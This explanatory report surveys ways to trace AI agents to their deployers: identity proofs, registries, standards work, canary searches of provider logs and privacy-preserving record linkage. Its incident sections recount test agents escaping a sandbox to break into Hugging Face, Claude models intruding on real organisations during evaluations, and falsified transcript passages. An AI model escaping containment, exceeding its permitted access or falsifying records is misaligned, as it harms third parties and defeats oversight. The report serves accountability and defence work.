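1. The device photographs the person operating the agent and compares the face with a stored template.
2. The proof shows that the agent's configuration matches the hash in the public registry.
3. For each step of the task, the proof shows that the registered program processed the inputs correctly. Each proof also verifies the previous one, so nobody can reorder or replace the steps.
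4. A related technique shows that answers from outside, such as those of a language model, came from the server they were supposed to come from.
5. The other party checks a credential, signed with the user's key, that states what the agent may do.

If this worked as intended, someone running a different program couldn't use a stolen key, and actions would be connected to a person much more firmly than they are by an account. Lin and colleagues argue that earlier identity systems helped others find and recognise agents but did not tie an agent's actions to a human who could be held liable.

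The face check looks like the weakest part. The proof shows that two sets of facial measurements are similar, without revealing either. The agent's configuration contains the stored template, so a thief who copied the configuration could also submit the template in place of a new photograph. Preventing this would require proof from the camera that it had just taken the picture.

Two copies of one program with the same configuration and user would have the same identifier, so an investigator would need their separate chains of proofs to tell them apart. An agent that edits its own configuration would stop matching the registry until its user paid for an update. In tests, an update used about 129,000 units of gas, the measure of computation that Ethereum users pay for, and registering an agent used about 508,000, compared with 21,000 for a simple payment. If the language model runs on another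 company's server, the proof shows which server answered but does not cover the model's internal workings.

#### Registries

A registry is a directory that links an agent's name to information about the agent. The domain seller GoDaddy has proposed an Agent Name Service based on domain names, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Lin and colleagues mention a similar service that resembles the internet's system for looking up websites. They also mention ERC-8004, a proposal for validating agents on a blockchain.

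In a registry based on domain names, a valid entry would normally show that whoever controls the domain vouches for the agent. That is more useful when the domain belongs to a well-known company than when someone registered it yesterday under a false name. Chan and colleagues face the same difficulty with agents that people run on their own computers. They take inspiration from Let's Encrypt, which automated issuing security certificates for websites. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a domain but not who the applicant is, so a similar service could give IDs to many agents without identifying any of their deployers.

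| Approach | What the identifier refers to | What a valid check leaves open | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The holder of a signing key | Which customer or instance, if they share the key | An IETF group is developing it |
| Workload identity | Running software within one organisation's systems | The person for whom it acts | SPIFFE is available; WIMSE's extensions are drafts |
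| OAuth delegation | An application and a user's account | Which running copy, and who controls the account | OAuth 2.0 and Token Exchange are standards; extensions for agents are drafts |
| BAID | Program, configuration and registered user | Which of several identical copies | Research prototype |
| Registries | A name, sometimes under a web domain | Who is behind the name | Several separate proposals |

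### The state of the standards

Web Bot Auth has moved fairly quickly, from a preliminary session on the IETF's July 2025 agenda to a working group on its November 2025 agenda. WIMSE heard a presentation on AI agents at the November meeting, but Kühlewind and Birkholz still cite its main documents as drafts ten months later. Flanagan reports that the OAuth group held a series of online meetings in September 2026 to examine whether its older assumptions suit agents that act with little human involvement.

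Delegation between organisations, which the flight example depends on, is less developed. The IETF draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (August 2026) describes the problem and deliberately offers no solution. Agents also have no single protocol for communicating. RIPE Labs' *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna* describes a rapid increase in competing and overlapping protocols, and a trace identifier would have to be preserved from one to another. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, is more optimistic about the standards bodies, and finds less duplication between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium than one might expect.

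The proposal to standardise audit records has had a mixed reception at the IETF. In May 2026 Kühlewind, Birkholz and Pamela Dingle of Microsoft requested a session that could lead to a new working group, under the name *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The IETF's history of the request shows that it was marked "Declined" on 6 July, without a reason. AUDIT did get a preliminary session at the November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter of a possible group. The September draft remains an individual proposal with no formal standing, and it expires in March 2027 unless it is renewed.

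NIST is working on guidance for applying existing standards. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), it asked companies what information an agent's identity should contain and whether it should last for one task or longer. It also asked how to link an agent's actions to a human authorisation and how to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. The standards under consideration include OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP.

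The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The NIST centre responsible, the NCCoE, now offers a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. It plans to build a working example with commercial products and publish a guide to it, but it is still developing the project description.

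Booth and colleagues limit the initial project to agents inside businesses, where the business can control both the agents and the systems they use. They exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so the initial project would not cover an agent like MJ Rathbun, which came to a volunteer project from an unknown computer. A later stage might cover agents that individuals run or that deal with the public.

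## Searching the model provider's logs

When an agent carries no identifier, an investigator can still ask the company that hosts the agent's model to search its logs. In July 2026, Hugging Face had a detailed record of an attack by AI agents but did not know which company to ask.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the link

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that require an agent to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran the agents in an environment with no intended route to the open internet. The agents got out through a flaw in Artifactory, the program that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke into its production systems between 11 and 13 July.

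Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an attack on the company carried out entirely by an autonomous agent system, with more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face detected and removed the intruder and replaced the stolen credentials, but it did not know which model had driven the attack, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone can download. When its staff tried to analyse the attack log with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff used a downloadable model on their own computers instead.

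Network addresses were little help because the agents had taken over a computer belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and worked from there. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this computer. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which combines those logs with the company's own to reconstruct about 17,600 actions.

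According to OpenAI's technical report, an earlier alert, on 27 June, led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July staff found that someone had gained administrator access to Artifactory. They took it offline, and testing resumed two days later. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Another internal alert followed on 19 July, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face.

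OpenAI connected its investigation to Hugging Face's on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had been using, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Drawing on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference, Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised from this reply that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported two more matching details.

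| Evidence in both investigations | Why it might have misled |
|---|---|
| Two Hugging Face credentials | The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where other attackers could have found them too |
| The outside storage account | Its password or key had also been public |
| The network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server | An outsider would have had little reason to use it, except to frame OpenAI |

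The credentials alone made a common source possible, and OpenAI's report says no more than that on this point. The server name is much stronger evidence, and all three together leave little doubt. Hugging Face's records therefore contained a clue pointing to OpenAI, although an unfamiliar server name is easy to overlook among thousands of events.

OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its models were responsible. OpenAI was both the model provider and the deployer, so no one had to trace a customer. It was harder to work out which agent had done what. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 separate agents had taken part in what Hugging Face had described as one agent system. They also found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so even a provider's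 records may need checking against another party's.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

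In these cases, Anthropic started from its own transcripts of the models' commands and the results, and could work out from them whose systems the models had entered. By 30 July it had reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the activity, so no outside report would have prompted a search. One victim was a security company whose scanner had automatically installed a malicious software package that Claude had published. Claude had no information about the company when it uploaded the package.

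In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had also missed because it left out the relevant set of transcripts. Staff had come across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

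Like blocking in entity resolution, the simple scan narrowed the search enough to make it practical, but Claude never reviewed anything the scan left out. The search found the four known incidents again, which is some reassurance but only weak evidence that it would catch a kind of incident nobody had seen before.

Anthropic's count excludes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August from its own testing of a Claude model. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

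OpenAI and Anthropic searched records of their own tests. A provider searching the logs of customers' agents has far more sessions to go through, doesn't know what each agent is supposed to be doing, and has good reason not to read everything. It therefore needs someone outside the company to tell it what to look for.

### Placing a canary

Chocron and colleagues propose that investigators put a canary, a distinctive signal, into something the agent is about to read. An agent that relies on a hosted model normally has to send what it reads to the provider, so the signal should appear in the provider's log within moments. Their protocol works as follows:

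1. A victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority picks *k* signals at random from a longer list and keeps its choice secret.
2. It places the signals in content that the agent will read, and records when the agent reads them.
3. It sends the signals, a short time window and a threshold, *m*, to every participating provider.
4. Each provider checks the model inputs of all sessions active in that window. It ranks those that contain at least *m* of the *k* signals and looks up their customer accounts.

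Here *m* is a number of detected signals, not the linkage probability also called *m*. The provider can warn or suspend the customer, or pass the result to the authority for further investigation. The provider runs the search internally, so the authority does not see unrelated customers' sessions.

If the agent answers messages or phone calls, the authority can contact it directly. Otherwise the authority has to predict where the agent will go next. An agent that harasses one person will probably return to that person's page, and one that is working through a company's staff directory will probably reach the next name. The authority can place a canary file there and set an alert for when something opens it. If the authority guesses wrong, the agent never reads the canary, so the authority misses a link but doesn't make a false one.

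### Exact strings

The simplest canary is an exact string, such as a made-up reference number in a message to a customer-service agent. The provider only has to search its logs for that string. A long random string is extremely unlikely to occur by chance, so one signal is enough, and *k* and *m* are both 1.

Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they inserted into conversations and every random identifier they put in test web servers' responses, as long as the deployer did not filter what the agent read. Web pages were less reliable, because an agent's software may discard or summarise parts of a page before the model receives it. In the reported results, ordinary text-extraction tools preserved nearly all the visible strings. When another language model extracted the text, it kept each of those strings more than 60% of the time. Speech recognition can also garble a code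 read out over the phone.

Under Chocron and colleagues' definition, the signal can be any passage that the agent read, artificial or not, provided it is long enough to be unique within the window. A victim's email to a scam agent might therefore serve as the signal, even if nobody had planned a search when the victim wrote it.

A unique string can still lead the provider to the wrong customer if another customer's model also reads it. This is unlikely in a private conversation, but on a public page, such as the GitHub thread where MJ Rathbun's submission appeared, other agents and readers' chatbots might read it too. Searching a narrow time window excludes most of them, and the provider has to check the remaining sessions for the harmful action.

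### Combinations of meaning and style

An exact string disappears if software rewords the text, so Chocron and colleagues also use signals based on meaning, style or structure. These might be the caller's mood and choice of topic in a phone call, or the layout and purpose of a web page. A classifier, a program trained to recognise such properties, looks for them in the session's text or in the model's internal activity.

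Each property is common by itself (many callers are angry, for example), so the provider searches for a combination. If the authority plants five properties and sets the threshold at three, a session counts as a candidate when the classifier detects at least three of them. For web pages with five planted properties, raising the threshold from four to five cut the share of unmarked pages wrongly selected (the false-positive rate) from 10.6% to 2.0%. It also cut the share of marked pages found (recovery) from 96.9% to 86.3%.

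The last column of this table applies the measured rates to a window with 100,000 unrelated sessions.

| Type of content | Planted (*k*) | Required (*m*) | Recovery | False-positive rate | False candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 10,600 |
| | 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 2,000 |
| | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 230 |
| Conversations | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 200 |
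| Cybersecurity exercises | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 3,600 |
| | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 1,800 |

Even the strictest conversation setting leaves 200 false candidates and a 21% chance that the right session is not among the candidates. Ranking them helps only a little, because sessions that pass this threshold have six to nine of the planted properties, and about 200 sessions would therefore share four possible scores.

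Chocron and colleagues compare the output to the alerts of an intrusion-detection system, which staff review before acting. Reducing 100,000 sessions to 200 lets staff search the remaining sessions for the harmful action itself. A session's presence on the list is not enough to identify it as the one responsible.

An authority that stays in contact with the agent could plant a second set of properties and search again. With five properties and a threshold of three, each search of the conversations would select 1.5% of unrelated sessions. If the errors in the two searches were independent, about 23 of the 100,000 unrelated sessions would pass both, and the right session would pass both 93% of the time.

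The errors are probably not independent, though. In the cybersecurity tests, an ordinary session set off an average of 6.3 of the 28 detectors. If the properties occurred independently, seven chosen at random would all appear in at most about one in 34,000 ordinary sessions. The measured rate was 1.8%, or about one in 56. Some sessions evidently have many of the properties at once, and these would tend to pass a second search too. Dependence between fields causes the same problem in record linkage.

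### How far to trust the rates

For these tests, Chocron and colleagues had a small language model write 200,000 twelve-turn conversations about everyday requests for help. About 180,000 of them served as the unmarked comparison. An agent that has worked for days would have a much longer session, with more opportunities for each property to appear by chance, so the false-positive rate in a real log could be considerably higher.

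The web pages were real, but each test used a single page, and a browsing agent may read dozens in one session. The cybersecurity figures come from an agent attempting fifteen purpose-built exercises, and the false-positive rates were measured on only 150 unmarked sessions. A rate of 3.6% is about five of those sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 8%, or 1,000 to 8,000 false candidates in the window of 100,000.

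The marked web pages and cybersecurity sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones. Chocron and colleagues did not compare texts of equal length, and they acknowledge that the recovery rates may partly reflect the extra text the detectors had. The exact-string results are less vulnerable to these problems, since a random code remains rare even in a longer session.

All the rates in the table are for cases where nobody is trying to defeat the search. Deliberately rewriting what the agent reads lowers recovery, but also tends to make the agent worse at its task.

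### Why watermarks and fingerprints do not replace a search

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. In a common design, the software divides the model's vocabulary into two lists before choosing each word and slightly favours words from one of them. A detector that can reconstruct the lists checks whether a text contains more of the favoured words than chance would explain. Model fingerprinting instead identifies a model from how it responds to selected questions, or from a pattern its developer trained into it.

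Chocron and colleagues argue that both methods address the wrong question, because they can suggest which model produced a text but not which customer was using it. Thousands of customers may use the same model, and only the provider's records connect a session to one of them. An investigator can instead pass a canary to the agent so that it ends up in those records.

A provider could in principle give every customer a different watermark. To trace a harmful text, it would have to test the text against every customer's watermark, and the chance of a false match would grow with the number of customers. The method would also be of little use when an agent causes harm by clicking or running commands and leaves no long text. Ordinary watermarks and fingerprints are more useful at an earlier step, where they can help the authority identify which model an agent probably uses and so which companies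 to ask.

### When a provider search fails

No provider can search for an agent whose model runs on the deployer's own hardware. But many deployers rent access to downloadable models from hosting companies. These companies keep customer accounts, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they may be able to search for the agent.

The provider may also have deleted the records before anyone asks for them. Chocron and colleagues assume only that the provider keeps its log for a limited time. The incidents of 2026 suggest how long that needs to be. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack begins on 9 July, and Hugging Face and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. If OpenAI had kept its records for only a week, nearly all of those covering the attack would have been gone by then. Anthropic was able to find its January incident in August only because it still had the test transcripts. A provider may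 keep records of customers' sessions for a much shorter time than those of its own tests, or may have agreed with a customer not to keep them at all.

A planted canary reduces this problem, because the authority knows when the agent read it and can send the request the same day. A fast request is even more important if the classifier uses the model's internal activity, which the provider would keep only briefly in a cache. A search based on an old email from a victim can work only if the provider still has the text.

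The authority also may not know which provider to ask. The protocol sends the request to all participating providers, but a company that has not joined will not search, and each additional company adds false candidates. If the deployer switches between models, the canary reaches only the provider whose model is running when the agent reads the content. The log may also lead to an intermediary, such as a company that sells ready-made voice agents and makes all its customers' model calls through one account. The authority would then need that company's records too.

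Getting the agent to read a canary can be the hardest part. An intruder was reading Hugging Face's files for about two days. If Hugging Face had noticed the attack in time and been willing to let it continue, it could have planted a file with a unique name, and OpenAI might then have found that name by searching its records of the tests. The search would not necessarily have shown which agent opened the file. The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, so the name could have appeared in the sessions of agents that had never accessed Hugging Face. Someone who learns of a single harmful action after it is over cannot plant anything, and has to hope that the agent read something distinctive beforehand.

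A successful search identifies a customer account, but the account's owner may be another victim. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that other people had accidentally exposed, so some of their actions appeared under the accounts of uninvolved users. If an agent runs on a stolen API key, suspending the account would still cut the agent off from that provider's models, but the account's owner would not be the person who deployed it.

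## Linking records without showing them to the other party

Suppose a code-hosting site has suspended an account called acme-ops because its agent harassed volunteers, and a freelance marketplace has received complaints about an agent that uses the account acmeops. Staff at both companies suspect that the same deployer runs both agents. They could find out more by comparing customer records, but most of those records concern people who have done nothing wrong, and privacy law may forbid the exchange. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) points out that laws in the EU, Canada and California treat even network addresses as personal information, with exceptions for cybersecurity only when strictly necessary.

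Medical researchers face similar restrictions when they link patients' records from different hospitals. Their field produced much of the work on privacy-preserving record linkage, which finds matching records while hiding the details it compares.

### Keyed hashes

Two platforms can link records without showing each other their account names by hashing the names with a secret key that they share. The same name and key always give the same hash. The platforms send their hashes to a third party, the linkage unit, which does not have the key. The linkage unit looks for identical hashes and reports which records agree without learning the names. If the hashes did not depend on a key, anyone could hash a list of likely names and look for the results. The platforms should not compare the hashes themselves, because each has the key and could test guesses against the other's list.

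Comparing hashes finds only exact matches. In *Privacy-preserving record linkage using Bloom filters* (2009), Schnell, Bachteler and Reiher explain that changing one bit of a hash function's input should ideally change half the bits of its output. You therefore can't tell from the hashes of acme-ops and acmeops how similar the names are.

Exact matching is useful for official numbers because two numbers that differ by one digit can belong to different people. For this reason, a German project described in *Concept and feasibility of privacy-preserving record linkage of cancer registry data* relied on exact agreement of a ten-character health insurance number. Exact matching can do harm when applied to names, and Binette and Steorts cite Georgia's "exact match" law, under which a typing error could put a voter's registration on hold.

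Hashing several combinations of details allows records to match despite some errors. Bell, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system*, tested commercial software that hashes 18 combinations. One combination is surname, first initial, gender and date of birth. A misspelt surname changes this combination, but a misspelt first name may not.

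### Comparing similar names with Bloom filters

Schnell and his co-authors found a way to measure how similar two names are after encoding them. It starts by splitting each name into pairs of adjacent characters:

| Name | Pairs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| acme-ops | ac, cm, me, e-, -o, op, ps | 7 |
| acmeops | ac, cm, me, eo, op, ps | 6 |

The names share five pairs. Their Dice similarity is twice that number divided by the total number of pairs in the two names, or 10/13, about 0.77.

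To hide the pairs, each platform enters them in a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. Keyed hash functions assign each pair to certain positions, and the platform changes the bits there to 1. With two hash functions, if no two different pairs share a position, acme-ops sets 14 bits and acmeops sets 12. The two filters have ten of these bits in common, so the similarity is 20/26, still 0.77. The linkage unit can calculate this from the filters alone.

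Errors arise when different pairs land on the same position, which is called a collision. If "eo" in one name and "e-" in the other share a position, the filters have 11 bits in common, and the similarity rises to 22/26, or 0.85. A collision between two pairs that both names contain, such as "ac" and "ps", lowers the similarity to 18/24, or 0.75, because each filter and the overlap lose one bit.

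In an example from Schnell and colleagues, SMITH and SMYTH have a similarity of 0.67 before encoding and 0.76 when encoded in 30-bit filters. Longer filters have fewer collisions. With 1,000 bits and 30 hash functions, as in one of their simulations, the expected similarity of acme-ops and acmeops is about 0.80. Two seven-letter names with no pairs in common would score about 0.16 instead of 0. A threshold that works on plain names may therefore be too low for encoded ones. Using fewer hash functions reduces the error but makes the names easier to recover, because each bit is more likely to represent a single pair.

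### Finding only the common items

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items that appear on both their lists without a linkage unit. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) traces the earliest protocol to the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret over a public channel. In outline, it works like this:

1. Both platforms convert their items to numbers with the same hash function *H*. The first platform chooses a secret exponent *a*, and the second chooses *b*.
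2. The first platform raises its numbers to the power *a* and sends them to the second, which raises its own to the power *b* and sends them back. The arithmetic makes it impractical to work out the exponents.
3. Each platform raises the numbers it has received to its own exponent.
4. An item *x* on both lists has now become *H*(*x*)^(*ab*) on both sides, because the order of the exponents makes no difference. The platforms compare these results to find the common items.

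The platforms learn which items they share, and usually how long the other list is. Some versions reveal only the number of common items, according to *PrivacyGo* (2025). Two platforms could use that count to decide whether an investigation is worthwhile before either asks for names. Comparing several identifiers at once can reveal more than intended. One system that *PrivacyGo* discusses discloses the overlap for every subset of the identifiers, which gives 15 counts for four identifiers.

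The usual protocols find only exact matches, so they would not match acme-ops with acmeops. Researchers are developing versions that find approximate matches, such as the one in *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026).

A more serious weakness is that a participant can submit items it does not hold. IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a dishonest platform could submit a large share of them and learn many of the addresses on the other platform's list. This attack would not work on long random signing keys, because nobody could guess them.

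### Calculating with data that no one can read

Secure multi-party computation allows several servers to calculate a result from data that none of them can read. *Accelerating Privacy-Preserving Medical Record Linkage* (Mağara, Dietrich and colleagues, 2024) uses three servers. Each data holder splits every number into two random-looking shares that add up to it, and gives one share to each of two servers. For the number 7, one server might receive 5,212 and the other −5,205. These two servers can add numbers by each adding its own shares. They need the third server for harder operations, and it sees only disguised values.

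The data holders encode each name as 900 bits, one for each pair of adjacent characters from a 30-character alphabet. This avoids the collisions that Bloom filters can produce. The servers use the shares to calculate the Dice similarity of names, which would be 0.77 for acme-ops and acmeops. They also compare dates and postcodes exactly, combine the results into a weighted score, and return the best candidate if its score is above a threshold. The data stay private as long as all the servers follow the protocol and no two of them pool what they see.

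Comparing one record with 10,000 others took 8.74 seconds on a fast network and 28 seconds on a slower one. That is quick enough for a single suspended account, but comparing two lists of 10,000 accounts would take about a day even on the fast network. In *The use of differential privacy for privacy-preserving record linkage*, Ziyad, Christen and colleagues (2026) say that such computational demands have so far kept the method out of practical use.

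### Who learns what

| Method | Type of comparison | What a third party learns | What the platforms learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed hashes | Exact | Which hashes agree, and how often each occurs | Which of their records matched |
| Bloom filters | Approximate | How similar the records are, and how often each bit is set | Which of their records matched |
| Private set intersection | Usually exact | No third party needed | The common items, and usually the length of the other list |
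| Secure multi-party computation | Exact or approximate | The size of the databases, unless the owners disguise it | The result |

All four methods hide the records that don't match, but a match can itself be sensitive. *Information Leakage in Data Linkage* (Christen, Schnell and Vidanage, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of linking employment records to a database of HIV patients. If the owner of the employment database learns which of its records matched, it learns who probably has HIV, no matter how well the encoding hides the names.

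Medical projects can avoid this by sending the matches to a separate organisation that assembles the data for researchers, although that organisation then receives details of people who did not match. Platforms investigating an agent have to see the matches themselves, because they need to know which account to act on. If one platform submits a list of accounts it suspended for fraud, the other learns from each match that one of its customers is under suspicion.

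Christen and colleagues call collusion between a data owner and the linkage unit one of the biggest weaknesses of current methods. If one platform gave the linkage unit its key and settings, the unit could test guesses against the other platform's encoded records.

### Accuracy compared with plain data

*A blinded evaluation of privacy preserving record linkage with Bloom filters* (Randall, Wichmann and colleagues, 2022) reports the most informative test, which linked 68,955 death records to 5.6 million hospital records in Western Australia. A team at Curtin University linked encoded data without access to the names or the correct answers, while the state health department linked the unencoded data. Both teams found exactly the same hospital records for 99.3% of the death records.

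The plain linkage found extra hospital records for 432 deaths, most of them correctly. About two thirds of these differences arose because the teams had accidentally applied different blocking rules, so the encoding itself reduced accuracy very little. The Curtin team had an advantage, though, because the department had given them blocking rules it had refined over many years.

Bell and colleagues compared their hashing software with a system that matches patients on plain data. Both looked for patients shared by two Los Angeles hospital systems, among about 849,000 people. The software scores each possible link, and users choose the minimum score for accepting one.

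| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed, strict threshold | 100% | 30.6% |
| Hashed, middle threshold | 99.4% | 92.2% |
| Hashed, permissive threshold | 98.7% | 96.8% |
| Plain data | 99.6% | 61.5% |

The hashed system had higher recall mainly because it used Social Security numbers, which the other system did not use, and not because of the hashing. All the recall figures are somewhat too high, because Bell and colleagues had no way to count matches that both systems missed.

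The threshold mattered far more than the encoding. At the middle setting, about 1,400 of the 231,000 links were probably false. That error rate may be acceptable in medical research, but a platform that used such links to suspend customers would wrongly suspend many. The strict setting produced no false links in the sample reviewers checked, but it missed more than two thirds of the matches.

### Recovering names from encoded records

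A linkage unit that cannot reverse a hash can still count how often it occurs. The Curtin team found two encoded addresses so common that it assumed they were placeholders such as "No Fixed Address" and removed them. An attacker can also use frequencies to recover names, because the bits for common letter pairs are set more often than those for rare ones.

Ziyad and colleagues tried a simple attack of this kind on North Carolina's voter register. They recovered all of the twenty most common values when each filter contained only a first name or only a surname, but none when each filter combined the name with a street address and zip code. However, Randall and colleagues note that combining all the fields in one filter lowers linkage quality. The Western Australian test used a separate filter for each name, so its 99.3% comes from the design that is easier to attack.

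Other attacks use the similarities between records, which encoding preserves. An attacker who has an unencoded list of many of the same people can represent each set of records as a network, connecting similar records, and look for the best match between the two networks. *Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation* (2017) describes an attack like this on a linkage scheme from the UK's Office for National Statistics.

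*Breaking BAD?* (Armknecht and Schäfer, 2026) reports that such attacks had defeated every standard encoding except one, which mixes several bits of a Bloom filter into each bit of the final code. The paper then presents a new attack that defeats this encoding too. At the recommended settings, the new attack identified 905 of 1,000 artificial records, while an older attack identified 2. At other settings, the new attack identified up to 91.6% of them.

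This dataset uses a small number of names so that it contains the relationships the attack needs, which the usual test datasets lack. The success rate on real records could be much lower. The attacker also needs an unencoded list that overlaps with the encoded one. That may be hard to get for hospital patients, but many platforms display account names publicly.

#### Better encodings and added noise

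Armknecht and Schäfer propose a replacement called SAUL. In their tests, it withstood the known attacks and linked records more accurately than the scheme they had broken, though very similar records still reveal how similar they are. *Secure privacy-preserving record linkage system from re-identification attack* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also reports far fewer re-identifications with a new encoding. Both schemes need more testing by outsiders, since researchers broke one earlier alternative to Bloom filters within a year of its publication.

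Another countermeasure is to flip some bits at random. This can provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output depends on any one input. The parameter *ε* sets this limit. Smaller values mean more privacy, and the usual recommendation is a value between 0.001 and 1.

Ziyad and colleagues tested two ways of flipping bits by linking 1,000 records to about a million others that included exact copies of them. With a flip probability of 20%, the first method found over 84% of the correct links on average and the second over 99%. But *ε* was at least 13.9, which allows an output to be a million times more probable with one input than with another, and the simple attack still recovered all 20 first names. With a flip probability of 50%, the first method had an *ε* of 0 and found no correct links. Ziyad and colleagues call the current use of differential privacy in record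 linkage "nonsensical", because linkage has to identify individual records while differential privacy is meant to obscure them.

### An existing programme for sharing signals

Some organisations already pool their logs to detect attackers. CANARIE, which connects Canadian universities and research institutions to the internet, collects network logs from 106 of them. It flags any outside network address that contacts at least a set number of institutions within a certain time. According to Arpaci and colleagues, this rule detects 95% of attacks on multiple institutions. The institutions currently send their logs in plain text, so CANARIE sees far more than it needs.

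Arpaci and colleagues designed a form of private set intersection that would reveal only the addresses above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is three. The institutions share a secret key that CANARIE does not have, and each uses it to calculate a curve for every address in its log. The curve's shape depends on the address, but it always passes through zero at a known place. Three points are enough to determine the curve, and each institution sends CANARIE a different one. If three institutions have seen the same address, their points give a curve that passes through zero there, whereas points for different addresses almost never do. CANARIE cannot determine the curve from only two points.

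CANARIE would then tell those institutions which of their entries matched, without learning the addresses. In a test with 33 institutions and up to 144,045 addresses each, the calculation took 170 seconds, while the best earlier method would have taken several days. The institutions could then exchange the suspicious addresses through a threat-sharing platform such as MISP.

The rule counts institutions rather than deployers, so if a company runs a popular agent product from a few addresses in its own data centre, unrelated customers could together push one of those addresses over the threshold. Arpaci and colleagues' method protects addresses below the threshold, but it cannot separate the customers behind an address above it.

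### What platforms could compare about agents

Encoded linkage works well for patient records because a date of birth never changes and a surname seldom does. The details two platforms hold about an agent and its deployer change much more often.

| Field | Suitable comparison | How a false link could arise | How easily the deployer can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account name or contact address | Approximate | Someone else chose a similar one | Very easily |
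| Signing key | Exact | Several deployers' agents share the key, or someone copied it | Easily, since a new key costs almost nothing |
| Payment account | Exact | Colleagues share it, or someone stole the card | With more effort, if the payment company checks identity |
| Network address or hosting company | Exact | Many customers use the same one | Easily, by renting another computer |

These comparisons would mostly find honest or careless deployers, since those who are not hiding may well use the same details everywhere. The absence of a link therefore means little. For example, MJ Rathbun's deployer said that the agent had its own accounts. If those accounts had new names and email addresses, they would have matched nothing else the deployer used.

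A payment account is probably the most useful field, because it is harder to replace than the others and may lead to a legal person. A similar name is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can register acmeops on a second platform, including someone who wants to get the owner of acme-ops into trouble. The link would be much stronger if both accounts were also paid for with the same card.

Platforms could also standardise names before encoding them. The software in the Western Australian test converted everything to lower case and removed punctuation, which would turn acme-ops into acmeops and allow an exact match with a keyed hash. But if one platform has separate customers called acme-ops and acmeops, standardising would give them the same code.

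### Checking a link that nobody can see

When investigators link plain records, they can show the accused both records and ask for an explanation. If the inputs are hidden, the accused may learn only that something matched. Private set intersection would report a match even if the other platform's entry were mistaken or invented. With Bloom filters, a similarity of 0.80 does not show which characters differ or how much of the score comes from collisions.

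Hidden inputs also make it harder for investigators to notice mistakes. In the Western Australian test, health department staff could look at the original names, and so discovered that some false links had joined twins. The Curtin team could see only which fields agreed. Randall and colleagues conclude that encoded linkage will always carry a greater risk of processing errors.

*Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure* (2024) proposes giving reviewers more detail when it is unclear whether two records match. The data owners encode those two records again with new secrets, so the extra detail reveals nothing about other records.

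Before acting against anyone, platforms could also treat a match between encoded records as a reason to request the two originals. They could keep the inputs, keys and settings so that an independent examiner can repeat the comparison. The encoding is meant to protect customers who have nothing to do with the case. Once the search has narrowed to one pair of accounts, showing those two records to the accused and the examiner does not expose any other customers.

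## Pseudonyms that only a legal process can open

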